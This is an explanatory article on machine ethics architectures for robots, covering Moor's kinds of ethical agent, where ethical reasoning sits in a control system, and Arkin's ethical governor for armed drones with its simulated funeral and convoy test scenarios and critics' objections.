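# Machine morality architectures: how robots have been built to make ethical decisions

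## Robot control and the idea of an explicitly ethical machine

Machine ethics, also called machine morality or artificial morality, is a field between artificial intelligence and philosophy whose researchers try to build moral decision-making into computers and robots. It concerns the conduct of the machine, whereas robot ethics usually concerns the conduct of the people who design, sell and use robots. A machine morality architecture is a plan for building moral decision-making into a working robot. It specifies which component contains the ethical rules or values, what information that component receives, and how its decision reaches the motors.

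Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) argued in *Why Machine Ethics?* that asking engineers to be careful is not enough, because hundreds of them may work on one machine, often in different companies, and nobody can fully predict how the whole will behave in a new situation. A robot that does harm in ignorance may be no more to blame than a toaster that catches fire, but they argued that this blamelessness gives too little protection to the people around a complex machine. To keep harm low, the robot needs some information about the harm it might do and has to use that information when choosing its actions. How much of this a robot can do depends first of all on its control system.

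### Reactive, deliberative and hybrid control

Under reactive control, a robot responds directly to what it senses, with little or no planning. If the sonar shows something close on the left, for example, the wheels turn right. Such a robot is fast and copes well with people who step into its path. The best-known reactive design is the subsumption architecture, which the roboticist Rodney Brooks introduced in 1986. It stacks simple behaviours and does without plans. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, recalled that Brooks-style robots were speeding around the laboratory while their planning rivals were still computing a route. However, there also seemed to be a limit to what they could do. Herbert, the most capable of them, fetched soda cans in an office, but Gat knew of no record that it ever completed a whole retrieval without a fault. Because a purely reactive robot has no memory,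 it may also drive into a smooth wall it detected a moment earlier if the wall reflects the sonar pulse away at an angle and vanishes from the readings.

Under deliberative control, by contrast, the parcel robot builds a model of the building from its sensor data, plans a route to room 221, and then carries out the plan. Planning takes time, and somebody may block the corridor before the plan is ready. If the robot turns into the wrong passage, it carries out all the remaining steps in the wrong place. Roboticists called the result "running researcher syndrome", because someone had to chase the robot and press the emergency stop.

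Around 1990 several groups, more or less independently, developed a hybrid deliberative/reactive architecture, in which a planner sets goals and tasks and fast reactive behaviours carry them out. Arkin and MacKenzie, in *Planning to Behave*, describe an early one from the Georgia Institute of Technology. A mission planner decides what the robot will do. A navigator picks a path of straight segments from a stored map, and a pilot selects and tunes the behaviours for each segment, such as moving towards a goal or avoiding obstacles. Planning then stops, and the behaviours run on live sensor readings, without the map. The planner runs again only if they fail to reach the goal. Stoytchev (2000), in *Combining Deliberation, Reactivity, and Motivation*, reported on a hybrid robot that delivered faxes in an ordinary office.

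Gat thought that the hybrids resembled each other for a good reason. They sort their programs by what each has to store. The fast feedback loops store almost nothing, the part that sequences behaviours stores memories of the past, and the planner stores predictions of the future. This matters for ethics because the harm a robot should avoid lies in the future, so either some component has to predict it while the robot is running, or a designer has to predict it beforehand and write a rule.

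Most robot control systems fit a scheme with three levels. *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017) illustrates it with a robot delivering a package. The top level generates long-term goals, such as delivering the package to room 221. The middle level turns the goal into tasks, such as following the corridor and opening the door. The bottom level turns tasks into motor actions, such as raising an arm or turning a wrist joint. The robot can act wrongly at any of these levels. The package may contain something nobody should deliver, the door may lead into a room where a doctor is examining a patient, or the arm may swing into a passer-by.

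### Implicit, explicit and full ethical agents

James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, introduced the terms the field still uses to describe how far ethics enters into a machine's workings. *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) starts with the ethical-impact agent, which is anything whose operation has good or bad effects, intended or not, such as a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent is designed with ethical considerations built in, typically safety or security, like a cash machine that checks the balance and limits the daily withdrawal. An explicit ethical agent represents ethical rules or values and uses them to choose its actions, and Moor expected it to work out a reasonable answer when its principles conflict. A full ethical agent can do all this and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity for thoughts that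 are about something). The standard example is a normal adult human.

The parcel robot is an ethical-impact agent when it carries someone's medicine. A bumper that cuts the motors on contact makes it an implicit ethical agent as well. It is an explicit ethical agent only if its software contains something like a duty to keep people from harm and that duty can change what the robot does.

Moor recommended the explicit agent as the target for research, because full agents might never exist and researchers who settled for implicit ones would be "content with too little". He suggested that a machine could do ethics without consciousness or free will, since chess programs have neither and play well because they get the right information and process it properly. The comparison is imperfect because chess has an agreed test of success, whereas, as Allen and colleagues observed, nobody has a clear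 task specification for moral behaviour. Moor proposed judging the robot on its reasons. People disagree too much about ethics for a simple comparison with human verdicts to settle the matter, so he would ask the robot to justify its decisions and see whether its justifications are as good as those of good human decision-makers. The objection he took most seriously was that computers lack common sense and do badly outside well-defined domains. In response, he hoped only that a robot might do well enough in a limited set of situations, such as distributing aid after a hurricane.

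The line between implicit and explicit agents is blurred, and researchers draw it in different places. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007), Moor conceded that the difference may sometimes be only a matter of degree. In *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (Robohub, 2015), Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the University of the West of England, granted that his own robot has no choice but to follow hard-coded rules for minimising harm and cannot justify its decisions afterwards, and he called it an "ethical zombie". He still counted it as explicit because it models the consequences of each possible action and applies an ethical rule to choose among them. Two years later, he and Dieter Vanderelst described explicitly ethical robots as able both to choose and to justify actions that prevent harm, a test the 2015 robot would fail.

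*Immune moral models?* (2022) uses a stricter definition, under which an explicit agent must know what is ethical and have enough autonomy to choose what is unethical. A machine is only implicit if its designers removed the unethical options in advance. This definition excludes robots with a component that blocks forbidden actions, and therefore much of the work since 2005. Moor's definition requires only that the machine represent ethical rules or values and act on them, and is more useful for comparing robot designs.

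### Top-down, bottom-up and combined approaches

A robot can represent a value that no programmer entered, so Allen, Smit and Wallach, in *Artificial Morality* (2005), sorted designs by where the ethics comes from. Wallach explained the distinction further in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots* (2007). In a top-down approach, the designers start from an ethical theory or code, which determines how the control system evaluates each course of action. In a bottom-up approach, the machine acquires its standards through learning, staged development like a child's, or simulated evolution. A combined approach supplies some values at the start and lets learning fit them to particular cases. This approach was originally called "hybrid", but it is unrelated to hybrid control.

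Most of the top-down work draws on two traditions in moral philosophy. Consequentialist ethics judges an action by its outcomes. Deontological ethics judges an action by whether it respects duties and rules, and holds that a good outcome does not by itself excuse breaking them. Virtue ethics, which goes back to Aristotle and focuses on the character of the person who acts, has had much less influence on machines, as *Machine Ethics* (2023) notes.

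Neither tradition is easy to implement in software. An action's consequences continue indefinitely, so a complete calculation would never finish, and duties can conflict or leave a case undecided. Engineers may prefer to treat ethics as another set of constraints on the program. Allen and colleagues distinguish hard constraints, which the machine must never violate, from soft ones, which it may stretch for the sake of another goal. Philosophers make the same distinction between absolute duties and prima facie duties, which hold unless a weightier duty overrides them. A robot built on constraints will behave inoffensively as long as it meets only situations of the kind its designers anticipated.

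Bottom-up methods promise more flexibility, but moral education is not very reliable even in humans. Wallach warned that learning and evolution are slow, even in a computer, and that it is unclear what goal an evolving moral machine should have.

### Asimov's laws as a test code

The most famous top-down code comes from fiction. In the 1940s Isaac Asimov, with help from the editor John W. Campbell, gave the robots in his stories three laws. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, to let one come to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders, except where obedience would break the First. The Third Law requires it to protect its own existence, unless this conflicts with the first two.

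Asimov's laws fail as a real code, and his own plots show how. Many of his stories involve conflicts between the laws or between orders from different people. Wallach adds that a robot would need many exceptions and a good knowledge of human motives to apply the laws sensibly. Obeying them literally would be worse. Moor remarks that the First Law could oblige a household robot to leave its owner and roam the world preventing harm, or lead a robot assistant to obstruct any plan that involves some risk, as most plans do. Roger Clarke, who reviewed the stories in the early 1990s, suggested that an engineer might well conclude from them that rules are the wrong way to build a moral robot.

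Vanderelst and Winfield knew of these objections but still programmed Asimov's laws into a robot for a practical reason. The laws address how a robot should treat people, which utilitarianism and other general theories leave open. They gave the laws no special moral standing. The strict order of priority also helps, because an observer of a small staged scene can work out which action the code requires and then watch whether the robot takes it. The Second Law applies when someone gives a spoken order, and the First and Third apply when there is a danger zone on the floor. The First Law's clause about inaction is the demanding part, because a robot that never moves injures nobody but can still violate it. Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, stresses that this clause makes the robot "morally proactive", meaning that it has to intervene. An experiment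 of this sort can show that the machinery applies a code, but not whether the code is good.

### Three ways to reach a verdict

Suppose the parcel robot's planner proposes putting its load down in front of a fire door. In roboticist Ronald Arkin's hybrid architecture, developed at Georgia Tech, a component checks the proposal against a list of machine-readable rules and blocks or changes it if it breaks one. In the logicist approach of Selmer Bringsjord and colleagues, the robot may act only if a program can prove, from an ethical code and a set of facts in formal logic, that the action is permissible. Winfield and Vanderelst give the robot a consequence engine, which simulates each possible next action so that the robot can compare what would happen to the people nearby. Each method can miss the danger in a different way. To detect it, Arkin's robot needs a rule that covers fire doors, Bringsjord's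 needs a code and a description of the scene from which the prohibition follows, and Winfield and Vanderelst's needs a simulation that includes a fire and people trying to get out.

### Chronology, 2005 to 2026

For the years up to 2017 the dates mostly follow the earlier work that Vanderelst and Winfield cite.

- 2005: The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, as it is now called, holds a symposium on machine ethics. The contributions include a way to mechanise deontic logic (the formal logic of what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden), a program that learns to apply duties to questions of informed consent, and a neural network that evaluates ethical decisions. Allen, Smit and Wallach publish their distinction between top-down and bottom-up approaches.
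- 2006: Moor publishes his four kinds of ethical agent. Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello set out the logicist approach.
- 2008: Arkin publishes his architecture, which he intends for military robots.
- 2010: Susan and Michael Anderson describe a robot that acts on an ethical principle.
- 2012: Arkin, Ulam and Wagner publish further work on the architecture, in simulation.
- 2014: Winfield, Blum and Liu put a consequence engine into a real robot.
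- 2015: Govindarajulu and Bringsjord extend the logicist work. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield apply formal verification, the mathematical checking of a program, to ethical choice in robots.
- 2017: Vanderelst and Winfield add an ethical layer to a humanoid robot.
- 2025: Winfield writes that there are still no ethical robots in real-world use and that machine ethics remains basic research by a very small community. Czyszczoń (2025) asks whether Moor's categories are of any use to regulators under the European Union's AI Act.
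- 2026: The field by now also includes robots that learn their rules from cases and correction, and robots under the direction of a language model, for which developers write a robot constitution, a set of rules of conduct in ordinary language.

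## Where ethical reasoning sits in a robot's control system

Designers have put the ethical part of a robot in different places, from the wiring between its sensors and wheels to its operating system. The choice affects how much information the ethical part has about an action, and whether it can start one. For example, a care robot might be driving to the kettle to make tea for an elderly woman when she gets up and walks towards a stove that is still hot. She is three metres from the stove and walks at half a metre per second, so the robot has six seconds to act. The robot is doing nothing wrong, but if it carries on she may burn her hand.

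### Arkin's formal account of behaviour

The US Army funded Arkin's architecture, whose mathematics concerns lethal force. Arkin told Robohub he believed personal care robots could use the same framework, because the whole point was to make the design general. For the tea robot, the mathematics would concern harmful actions instead of lethal ones.

Arkin and Briggs (2010), in *Governing Lethal Behavior*, define a behaviour β as a function from stimuli to responses, β(s) → r. Each stimulus is a pair, s = (p, λ), where p is a perceptual class, such as "person near hot stove", and λ is the robot's certainty that it has perceived one. If λ is below a threshold τ, the behaviour returns the null response, ∅, and does nothing. Otherwise, the designer can choose any function for the response.

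A robot runs several behaviours at once. One drives towards the kettle, another steers around furniture, and a third keeps the cup level. A single formula describes how their responses combine:

ρ = C(G ∗ B(S))

Here S is the list of current stimuli, and B is the list of behaviours that respond to them. G is a list of gains, which weight the responses, and C is the coordination function, which might add the weighted responses together or select the strongest. The result, ρ, is the overt response, meaning what the robot does.

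The design represents ethics with sets of overt responses. P contains every overt response the robot could make, and P_lethal contains the lethal ones. P_l-ethical is the subset of P_lethal that satisfies constraints taken from the laws of war and the rules of engagement (a force's orders about when it may fight). Each constraint is either a prohibition or an obligation. The remaining lethal responses form P_l-unethical, and the design is meant to keep the robot from ever making a response in that set.

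A robot can meet this goal by doing nothing, since the null response is never in P_l-unethical. Uncertainty also leads to the null response, which is a sensible default for a weapon, because a robot should hold its fire if it is unsure whether it has found a combatant. In the kitchen, however, the same default means that a behaviour that might have helped the woman stays inactive if the robot is 60% certain that she is near the stove and the threshold is 70%.

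### The four parts, and constraints inside each behaviour

Arkin adds four parts to a hybrid controller. The ethical governor acts on the coordinated response, ρ, before it reaches the motors. Ethical behavioural control and the ethical adaptor act earlier in the controller, on the behaviours and their coordination. The adaptor makes its changes after something has gone wrong. The responsibility advisor works with the human operator to make clear who is responsible for sending the robot out.

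Ethical behavioural control builds the constraints into each behaviour at design time. For every stimulus s_j, the response of behaviour β_i must lie outside R_l-unethical, the set of unethical lethal responses that a single behaviour could produce. The governor is named after the device that James Watt fitted to steam engines to keep their speed within bounds. Arkin and Briggs compare behavioural control to not shovelling too much coal into the engine in the first place.

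For the tea robot, a designer would constrain each behaviour separately. The driving behaviour might get a speed limit that falls as a person comes closer, and the pouring behaviour might stop the flow whenever a hand is near the spout. The designer then has to show that each constraint holds for every stimulus the robot can interpret, including combinations that never came up in testing. That may be feasible for pouring, which involves only a few perceptual classes, but it is much harder for a behaviour that responds to everything in the room. Once a constraint has been shown to hold, the robot needs no further check on that behaviour while it runs, so the constraint adds almost no delay.

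Even if each behaviour meets the ethical requirement separately, the robot can still cause harm when their responses are combined. Suppose a woman is straight ahead. One behaviour steers the robot left to avoid her, and another steers it right, with equal strength, to avoid a chair. Each response is harmless on its own, but if the coordination function adds them together, they cancel out and the robot drives into her. Even perfect behavioural control would therefore also need a check on the combined response.

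Arkin did not get far with behavioural control, and described his ideas for it as "initial thoughts" that needed more research before general use. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), written at the end of the Army project, lists prototypes of the governor, the advisor and the adaptor, but none of behavioural control, which would have produced safer behaviours and left less for the governor to filter out at the end. *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* still includes behaviours that keep within strict ethical bounds by design among the "daunting problems remaining".

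### Other places to put the ethics

A check between the controller and the motors can stop the final response, whichever behaviour produced it. Arkin's governor, a check of this kind, can also modify the response or request a new plan from the planner. It depends so little on the planner that a designer could fit it to a purely reactive robot. However, the errand for tea reaches this check as a command to roll forward at a certain speed, which breaks no rule, so the check lets it through.

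Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, put their ethical layer higher up, between the task and action levels. The task level sends it candidate tasks, such as going to the kettle or the cupboard, along with current sensor data. The layer simulates each task, and the woman reaches the stove in every simulation. A planner module then adds more tasks, such as going to a point on her path. The layer simulates these too and sends the best task to the action level.

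They chose this position because it suited Asimov's laws, the ethical code they used for testing. A code about how firmly to hold someone's arm would have to operate at a lower level of the control system. Their layer runs about once per second, a rate they chose by trial to avoid overloading their small humanoid robot's controller. This was fast enough in the laboratory, where the proxy human walked at about two centimetres per second, but the woman in the kitchen covers half a metre between evaluations. A layer in this position also does not check what happens within a task. If the robot's elbow swings towards her on the way to the kettle, the robot has to rely on ordinary collision avoidance to avoid hitting her.

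The layer that Vanderelst and Winfield designed can evaluate goals, tasks and actions. It could predict what would happen if the robot made tea, lifted the kettle, or moved its arm in a particular way. This requires a model of the robot's own controller, which translates a goal into the movements that would follow from it. Simulation might then show that making tea now would mean carrying boiling water across the woman's path, which nobody could tell from the goal alone. Because simulation takes time, Vanderelst and Winfield recommend evaluating only a few alternatives. They note that Donoso, Collins and Koechlin's best model of how people switch strategies assumes that a person considers no more than two or three. By default the alternatives come from the controller, so the layer cannot select going to the woman if the controller does not offer it.

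Govindarajulu and Bringsjord would put ethical reasoning in the operating system, beneath every other program on the robot. Bremner and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot guarding a prisoner of war, whose modules for self-defence and managing detainees conflict when the prisoner attacks it. An operating system capable of ethical reasoning could refuse to install conflicting modules, or override the robot's goals when they clash with an obligation or prohibition. *Logicist Machine Ethics Can Save Us* includes a drawing of a similar arrangement, with a four-layer "Moral/Ethical Stack" next to the ordinary "Robotic Stack". In the kitchen example, the conflict might come from a new tea-service module that never abandons an order. The operating system could reject the module at installation, when there is no hurry. If the conflict is only discovered while the woman is walking, the robot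 has to find its proof within six seconds.

Some designs do without reasoning. In the 1980s the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg described imaginary vehicles whose sensors connect directly to their motors. In his third type the sensors slow the motors down, so the vehicle lingers near a light. A designer can keep adding connections to such a vehicle until its behaviour as a whole fits an ethical specification. This has worked in simulation for several specifications, although the behaviour looked mechanical. The tea robot might have a connection that turns its wheels towards any person close to a source of heat. It would react almost immediately because no planner is involved. But it contains no representation of a duty to protect people, so it is at most an implicit ethical agent in Moor's sense, and it would not help a person heading for an open cellar door.

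Finally, a designer could make ethical considerations part of every decision instead of handling them in a separate part of the system. The tea robot would weigh possible harm along with speed and battery charge when it chose a route, filled a cup or pointed its camera.

| Place | What it can veto | What it can propose | Speed | Can engineers test it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inside each behaviour | That behaviour's own responses | Only reactions built in beforehand | Immediate | Yes, but not the combination of behaviours |
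| Between controller and motors | Any overt response | A modified response or a request to replan | One rule check per response | Yes |
| Between tasks and actions (Bremner and colleagues) | Any task | New tasks | About once per second | Yes, taking the simulated outcomes as given |
| All three levels (Vanderelst and Winfield) | Goals, tasks and actions | Nothing by default | Slower with each extra alternative | Yes, with an accurate model of the controller |
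| Operating system | Modules and actions | Whatever it can prove obligatory | Unhurried at installation, limited by proof time afterwards | The logic, but not its control over other modules |
| Reactive wiring | Nothing outright, though one signal can outweigh another | Only reactions built in beforehand | Immediate | No |
| Every decision | Any option | Any option | Varies with the decision | No |

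### Why a veto cannot prevent harm from inaction

A pure veto can only allow or block the action that the controller proposes. Suppose the tea robot's controller can propose driving to the kettle, fetching a cup or waiting. No veto rule can make the robot go to the woman, because the controller never proposes that action. If a designer forbade the robot to make tea while somebody was walking into danger, it would stop beside the kettle and the woman would still reach the stove.

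Bremner and colleagues argue that an ethical layer that can only veto actions is not enough, because the inaction clause of Asimov's First Law requires the layer to generate actions as well as judge them. Arkin's constraints include obligations, but an obligation in his governor is only another condition that a proposed use of force must meet before the robot may carry it out, so it does not by itself make the robot act.

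A robot could keep the veto and still perform a rescue if its controller proposed every possible task, so that the right one was always on the list. An earlier robot from the same research group did this by treating each square of its grid arena as a possible destination. Bremner and colleagues doubt that this would work in most real settings, where there are too many possibilities to simulate. They also point out that it requires changes to the controller, so engineers can no longer test the ethical layer independently. Requesting a new plan from the planner would not produce a rescue either, because the governor does so only after blocking something, and it has no reason to block driving to the kettle.

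A simpler solution is to give the controller a permanent goal of keeping people safe. The controller then includes going to the woman among its proposals, and the veto only has to remove the tea. This would work, but the rescue would depend on a goal in the controller, which puts an important part of the robot's ethics outside the component meant to contain it.

The limitation matters less for armed robots, because much of what Arkin wants from them is restraint. But stopping can cause harm even with an armed robot, and certainly in a kitchen, where a robot that freezes while tipping a kettle keeps pouring.

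An ethical layer that can intervene needs a better model of what people know and want than one that can only refuse, because its mistakes can obstruct people. A mistaken veto makes the tea late, but a mistaken rescue blocks the path of a woman who was going to turn the stove off. Bremner and colleagues' robot would make this mistake regularly, because its simulation assumes that the human does not know which objects are dangerous. Bremner and colleagues mention free will and dignity among the values that a robot in a home should take into account, but their rules rank a person's safety above that person's own orders.

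### A separate layer or ethics throughout

Vanderelst and Winfield accept that designers could spread ethical reasoning across the existing levels of control. The human brain probably works that way, using the same machinery for moral decisions as for others. The two researchers prefer a separate layer for practical reasons. It can act as a fail-safe by checking behaviour just before the robot carries it out, and engineers can examine it without understanding the rest of the controller. The comparison with the brain is a weak argument against a separate layer, because robots, unlike brains, may need to be certified before use.

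Bremner and colleagues provide some evidence for the practical argument. In an earlier attempt to verify an ethical consequence engine, researchers had to rebuild it in special-purpose languages and test it on a five-by-five grid. The resulting probabilities were very different from those in the robot experiments. One lesson they drew was that it is hard to extract an accurate model of ethical code tightly embedded in a larger program. In their own robot, they wrote the ethical rules with a separate software library, from which a program could build the model automatically. This is a good reason to separate the code, but they did not compare their robot with an integrated one, so the work does not show that a robot with a separate layer behaves better.

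The layer is also not fully separate from the rest of the control system, because it needs a model of the controller to simulate the robot's behaviour. If an update makes the robot drive faster but the layer is left unchanged, the layer will predict the wrong meeting point with the woman. The layer also depends on what the robot perceives. If the camera is pointing at the kettle, the simulation will not include the woman walking to the stove, and the layer will approve the tea. The experiments avoided this problem because four tracking cameras supplied everyone's position and the experimenters had labelled the dangerous object in advance.

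The strongest case for integration is in perception. Where the robot looks can matter as much to the woman as where it drives, and it has to choose where to look before the ethical layer has any danger to evaluate. A designer could have the layer propose looking around at regular intervals, but someone still has to decide how often, and how much delay to the tea is acceptable. Fast reactions also favour integration, since a layer that runs once per second is too slow to protect a hand from boiling water. For choices between tasks, a separate layer that can propose actions seems better, mainly because engineers can check it. Arkin's plan allowed for both, with constraints inside the behaviours and a check on their output.

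## The ethical governor: checking an action against rules before it is carried out

In 2009 Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan built a working prototype of the ethical governor to check a robot's output. It ran in MissionLab, a simulator from Arkin's laboratory. A simulated drone's controller could propose an attack, but the command reached the weapons only if the governor approved it. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that an army would want this for practical reasons, because violations of the laws of war lead to war-crimes charges, damage soldiers' morale and make local people more hostile. Armies train their troops to obey those laws for the same reasons, and he argued that their robots must obey them too.

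### From sensor data to logical statements

The governor turns the robot's information about the scene into logical statements and then tests its rules against them. A module called the evidence generator produces these statements from the controller's proposed response, the output of the perception system, details of the target, and mission data such as the boundaries of the kill zones, the areas where the drone may attack. Each statement, such as "the target is inside a kill zone" or "the target is close to a medical facility", is either true or false. The generator posts the statements on a blackboard, a shared memory that the rule-checking part of the program can read. It recomputes every statement whenever the controller proposes another response, so the governor always tests its rules against the current scene.

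The most important statement is "target is discriminated", which is true once the robot's certainty λ about what the target is passes the mission's threshold τ. The rules use λ only for this test, so with a threshold of 80%, being 81% certain has the same effect as being 99% certain. If λ is too low, the robot may not attack, though the design would let it manoeuvre for a better look.

### How the governor stores a rule

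Each constraint is a record with seven fields. One constraint in the prototype protects cultural landmarks. Its type is "prohibition", its origin is the laws of war, and another field shows that it is active for the current mission. A brief description and a full one explain the rule in words. The governor does not reason with these descriptions, but it can pass them on to explain why it blocked an attack. A classification, such as discrimination or proportionality, helps to settle the order in which the governor takes the constraints. The last field holds the logical form, which is the part the program actually tests:

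TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

If both statements are true, the prohibition is true, which means that the attack would violate it.

The governor keeps its constraints in two databases. Long-term memory holds the laws of war, which rarely change, and the design requires "two-key" permission to alter them. Short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for the current mission. Obligations to attack come only from the rules of engagement, because the laws of war supply only prohibitions.

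### The decision rule

The procedure runs only while the robot has authority to use lethal force, military necessity exists and somebody has accepted responsibility. When the controller proposes an attack on a discriminated target, a module called the constraint marshaller fetches every active constraint from both databases. The constraint interpreter, a logic program written in Lisp, then works out whether each logical form is true. If C_F is the set of active prohibitions and C_O the set of active obligations, the rule is:

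permit the attack only if every constraint in C_F is false and at least one constraint in C_O is true

The interpreter tests the prohibitions first and stops the attack if any is true. If all are false, an obligation must still require the attack, because permission alone is not enough. When either test fails, the interpreter sends a message to the lethality permitter, the gateway between the controller and the weapons, which replaces the attack with a non-lethal action. In the prototype, the drone resumed its mission. The governor also sends the planner the constraints that caused the refusal, so that the planner or a human commander can try something else. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the algorithm changes the target's status to noncombatant and notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner.

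Under this rule, missing information can either prevent an attack or allow one. An obligation gives the drone a reason to fire, so the drone holds its fire if the evidence for the obligation is missing. But a prohibition stops the drone only if its condition is true, so it has no effect when the evidence for that condition is missing. For example, if a village clinic is not on the map and the drone's sensors cannot recognise it, the system treats the target as not being close to a medical facility, and the ban on attacking hospitals does not protect the clinic.

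### The search for a proportionate attack

An attack that passes both tests still has to be proportionate. A module called the collateral damage estimator searches for a way to destroy the target with an acceptable amount of harm to civilians and buildings. Its designers wanted it to follow the political philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of double intention. Under this principle, soldiers must try to reduce harm to civilians as well as avoid aiming at them.

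The prototype used invented statistics for each weapon. Against a convoy of two to four vehicles, the drone's chain gun had a 2% chance of success, a Hellfire missile 20%, and a 500-pound GBU-12 bomb 90%. The distance within which noncombatants might be harmed was 1 foot for the gun, 20 feet for the missile and 2,000 feet for the bomb.

The search starts with the most effective weapon. From all the release positions where that weapon would destroy the target, it discards any that would violate a prohibition, for example because the blast would reach a hospital. It then estimates the casualties and structural damage for each remaining position and keeps the one with the lowest total. If that total is acceptable, the governor permits the attack from that position. If not, the search repeats these steps with a less effective weapon. If no weapon is left, the governor suppresses the attack.

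What counts as acceptable depends on the military necessity of destroying the target, on a scale from 1 (low) to 5 (high):

| Military necessity | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 4 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
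| 5 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

The values in this table are hypothetical, and they are the same for levels 3 and 4. A real version would need an authority to decide how many civilian deaths each level of necessity can justify.

The governor combines two kinds of ethics. Its prohibitions are absolute, so no military gain can justify bombing a hospital. For the attacks that remain, it adds up casualties and damage as a utilitarian would. However, the order of the search gives some priority to military success. The search stops at the first weapon with an acceptable release position, so it finds the least harmful way to use that weapon, which may not be the least harmful attack available.

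### The funeral and the convoy

Arkin's final report to the US Army describes test scenarios in MissionLab, two of which show in detail how the governor works. In both, a drone carries four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs along a fixed path over two kill zones. Military necessity is 2, so the governor can permit only low collateral damage. The designers set the controller to attack every enemy it identified so that the governor would have attacks to stop.

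In the first kill zone, the drone finds a group of enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery, and the controller orders an attack. The evidence generator records that the target is a group of soldiers, has been discriminated, is inside the kill zone, and is close to a cultural landmark, since a cemetery counts as one. Attacks near cultural landmarks are prohibited, so the interpreter suppresses the attack, and the governor reports the constraint responsible to the planner.

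In the second kill zone, the drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north, and a stationary taxi to the south. No prohibition applies, and the rules of engagement require the drone to attack enemy convoys, so the governor moves on to proportionality. It tries release positions for a GBU-12 bomb and rejects those from which the bomb would damage the hospital or the apartment building. It then selects a position that spares both buildings and keeps expected civilian casualties low. No position would rule out civilian deaths, and the governor permits the attack even though the bomb may kill the people in the taxi.

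The search checks the bomb before the Hellfire missiles, and it stops once it finds an acceptable release position for the bomb. A Hellfire, with its 20-foot radius, might have spared the taxi, though it would probably have failed to destroy the convoy.

The governor blocks the attack because the soldiers are in a cemetery, not because they are holding a funeral. If they buried their comrade in an open field, this prohibition would not apply. A human officer might still hesitate, because mourners are often civilians or because bombing a funeral could turn the local population against the army. The governor could take these reasons into account only if someone wrote a constraint about funerals and the drone could recognise a funeral.

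These runs show that the program applies its rules as its designers intended, and quickly enough for a simulated flight. They provide no evidence of how often a governor would prevent wrongful attacks in practice, because the designers wrote the scenes, the rules and the weapon statistics, and gave the governor correct information about every target and building. They acknowledged that accurate target recognition was a major assumption of the research. A more informative test would include perception errors, such as a wedding party labeled as soldiers, and measure how many the governor catches. It has no independent way to catch that error because it relies on the same label as the controller.

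### Can a robot recognise a civilian?

Critics of armed robots doubt that a machine can supply the information the governor needs. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, called for a ban on robots that select and attack human targets on their own. He thought that their sensors might detect a human but could reveal little else about the person. He also thought that programmers had no definition of a civilian they could turn into code, because the 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense and the 1977 protocol to the conventions defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant. Even with good sensors, he argued, robots would lack the common sense and battlefield awareness to interpret what they detected. He expected them to have some limited ability in narrow circumstances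 within fifty years, but suspected that matching human judgement might be computationally intractable.

Sharkey described Arkin's governor as a "back-end system" that relied entirely on information from other systems, which nobody had yet developed. It had no sensors of its own and could not tell a baby from a wounded soldier. This is a fair description of the prototype. He was less accurate when he wrote that the governor had no inference engine, since the prototype's interpreter is a very simple one.

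Sharkey also objected to words such as "ethical" and "humane", applying the computer scientist Drew McDermott's criticism of "wishful mnemonics", names that describe what programmers hope their code does. In an essay on bad habits in artificial intelligence, McDermott had suggested using names like "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone was still impressed. His criticism applies equally to the governor's own vocabulary. The governor's logic would work just as well if the statement "TargetDiscriminated" were called "G0034", but readers would then ask what makes the statement true.

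AI models have become far better at interpreting images and at common-sense reasoning since 2012, which weakens Sharkey's claims about sensing and about what computers could ever do. The lack of a definition is a more lasting problem, because a man with a rifle may be a fighter, a guard or a farmer, and a clear picture does not always show which he is.

Better recognition also does not guarantee that the certainty λ is right. Suppose that a recogniser is correct 90% of the time, for combatants and civilians alike, and that engineers tested it on equal numbers of each. It is then used in a town of 1,000 people, 100 of whom are combatants. It correctly labels 90 of the combatants, but it also labels 90 of the 900 civilians as combatants, so half of the people it labels as combatants are civilians. If the recogniser still reports 90% certainty, which was accurate in testing, a threshold of 80%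 will let all of those errors through. If it reports the true figure of 50%, the governor will block every attack. The governor therefore needs a perception system that can estimate its own reliability in each new place.

### Arkin's reply: better than soldiers

Arkin accepted that target discrimination was among the problems still to solve, and that it was too early to tell whether the venture would succeed. He replied to critics that a robot only has to behave better than human soldiers do in the same circumstances, because even an imperfect robot could then reduce civilian casualties.

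Arkin thought this possible for several reasons. A robot has no need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure about a target, even if it may be destroyed. It feels no fear or anger. Engineers can give it sensors that work through walls or in the dark, and it can combine information from many sources faster than a person can. It also need not be prone to "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress notice only what fits their expectations. Arkin believed that this contributed to the American warship USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot in a mixed team could also report misconduct by its human colleagues, and its presence might discourage such misconduct.

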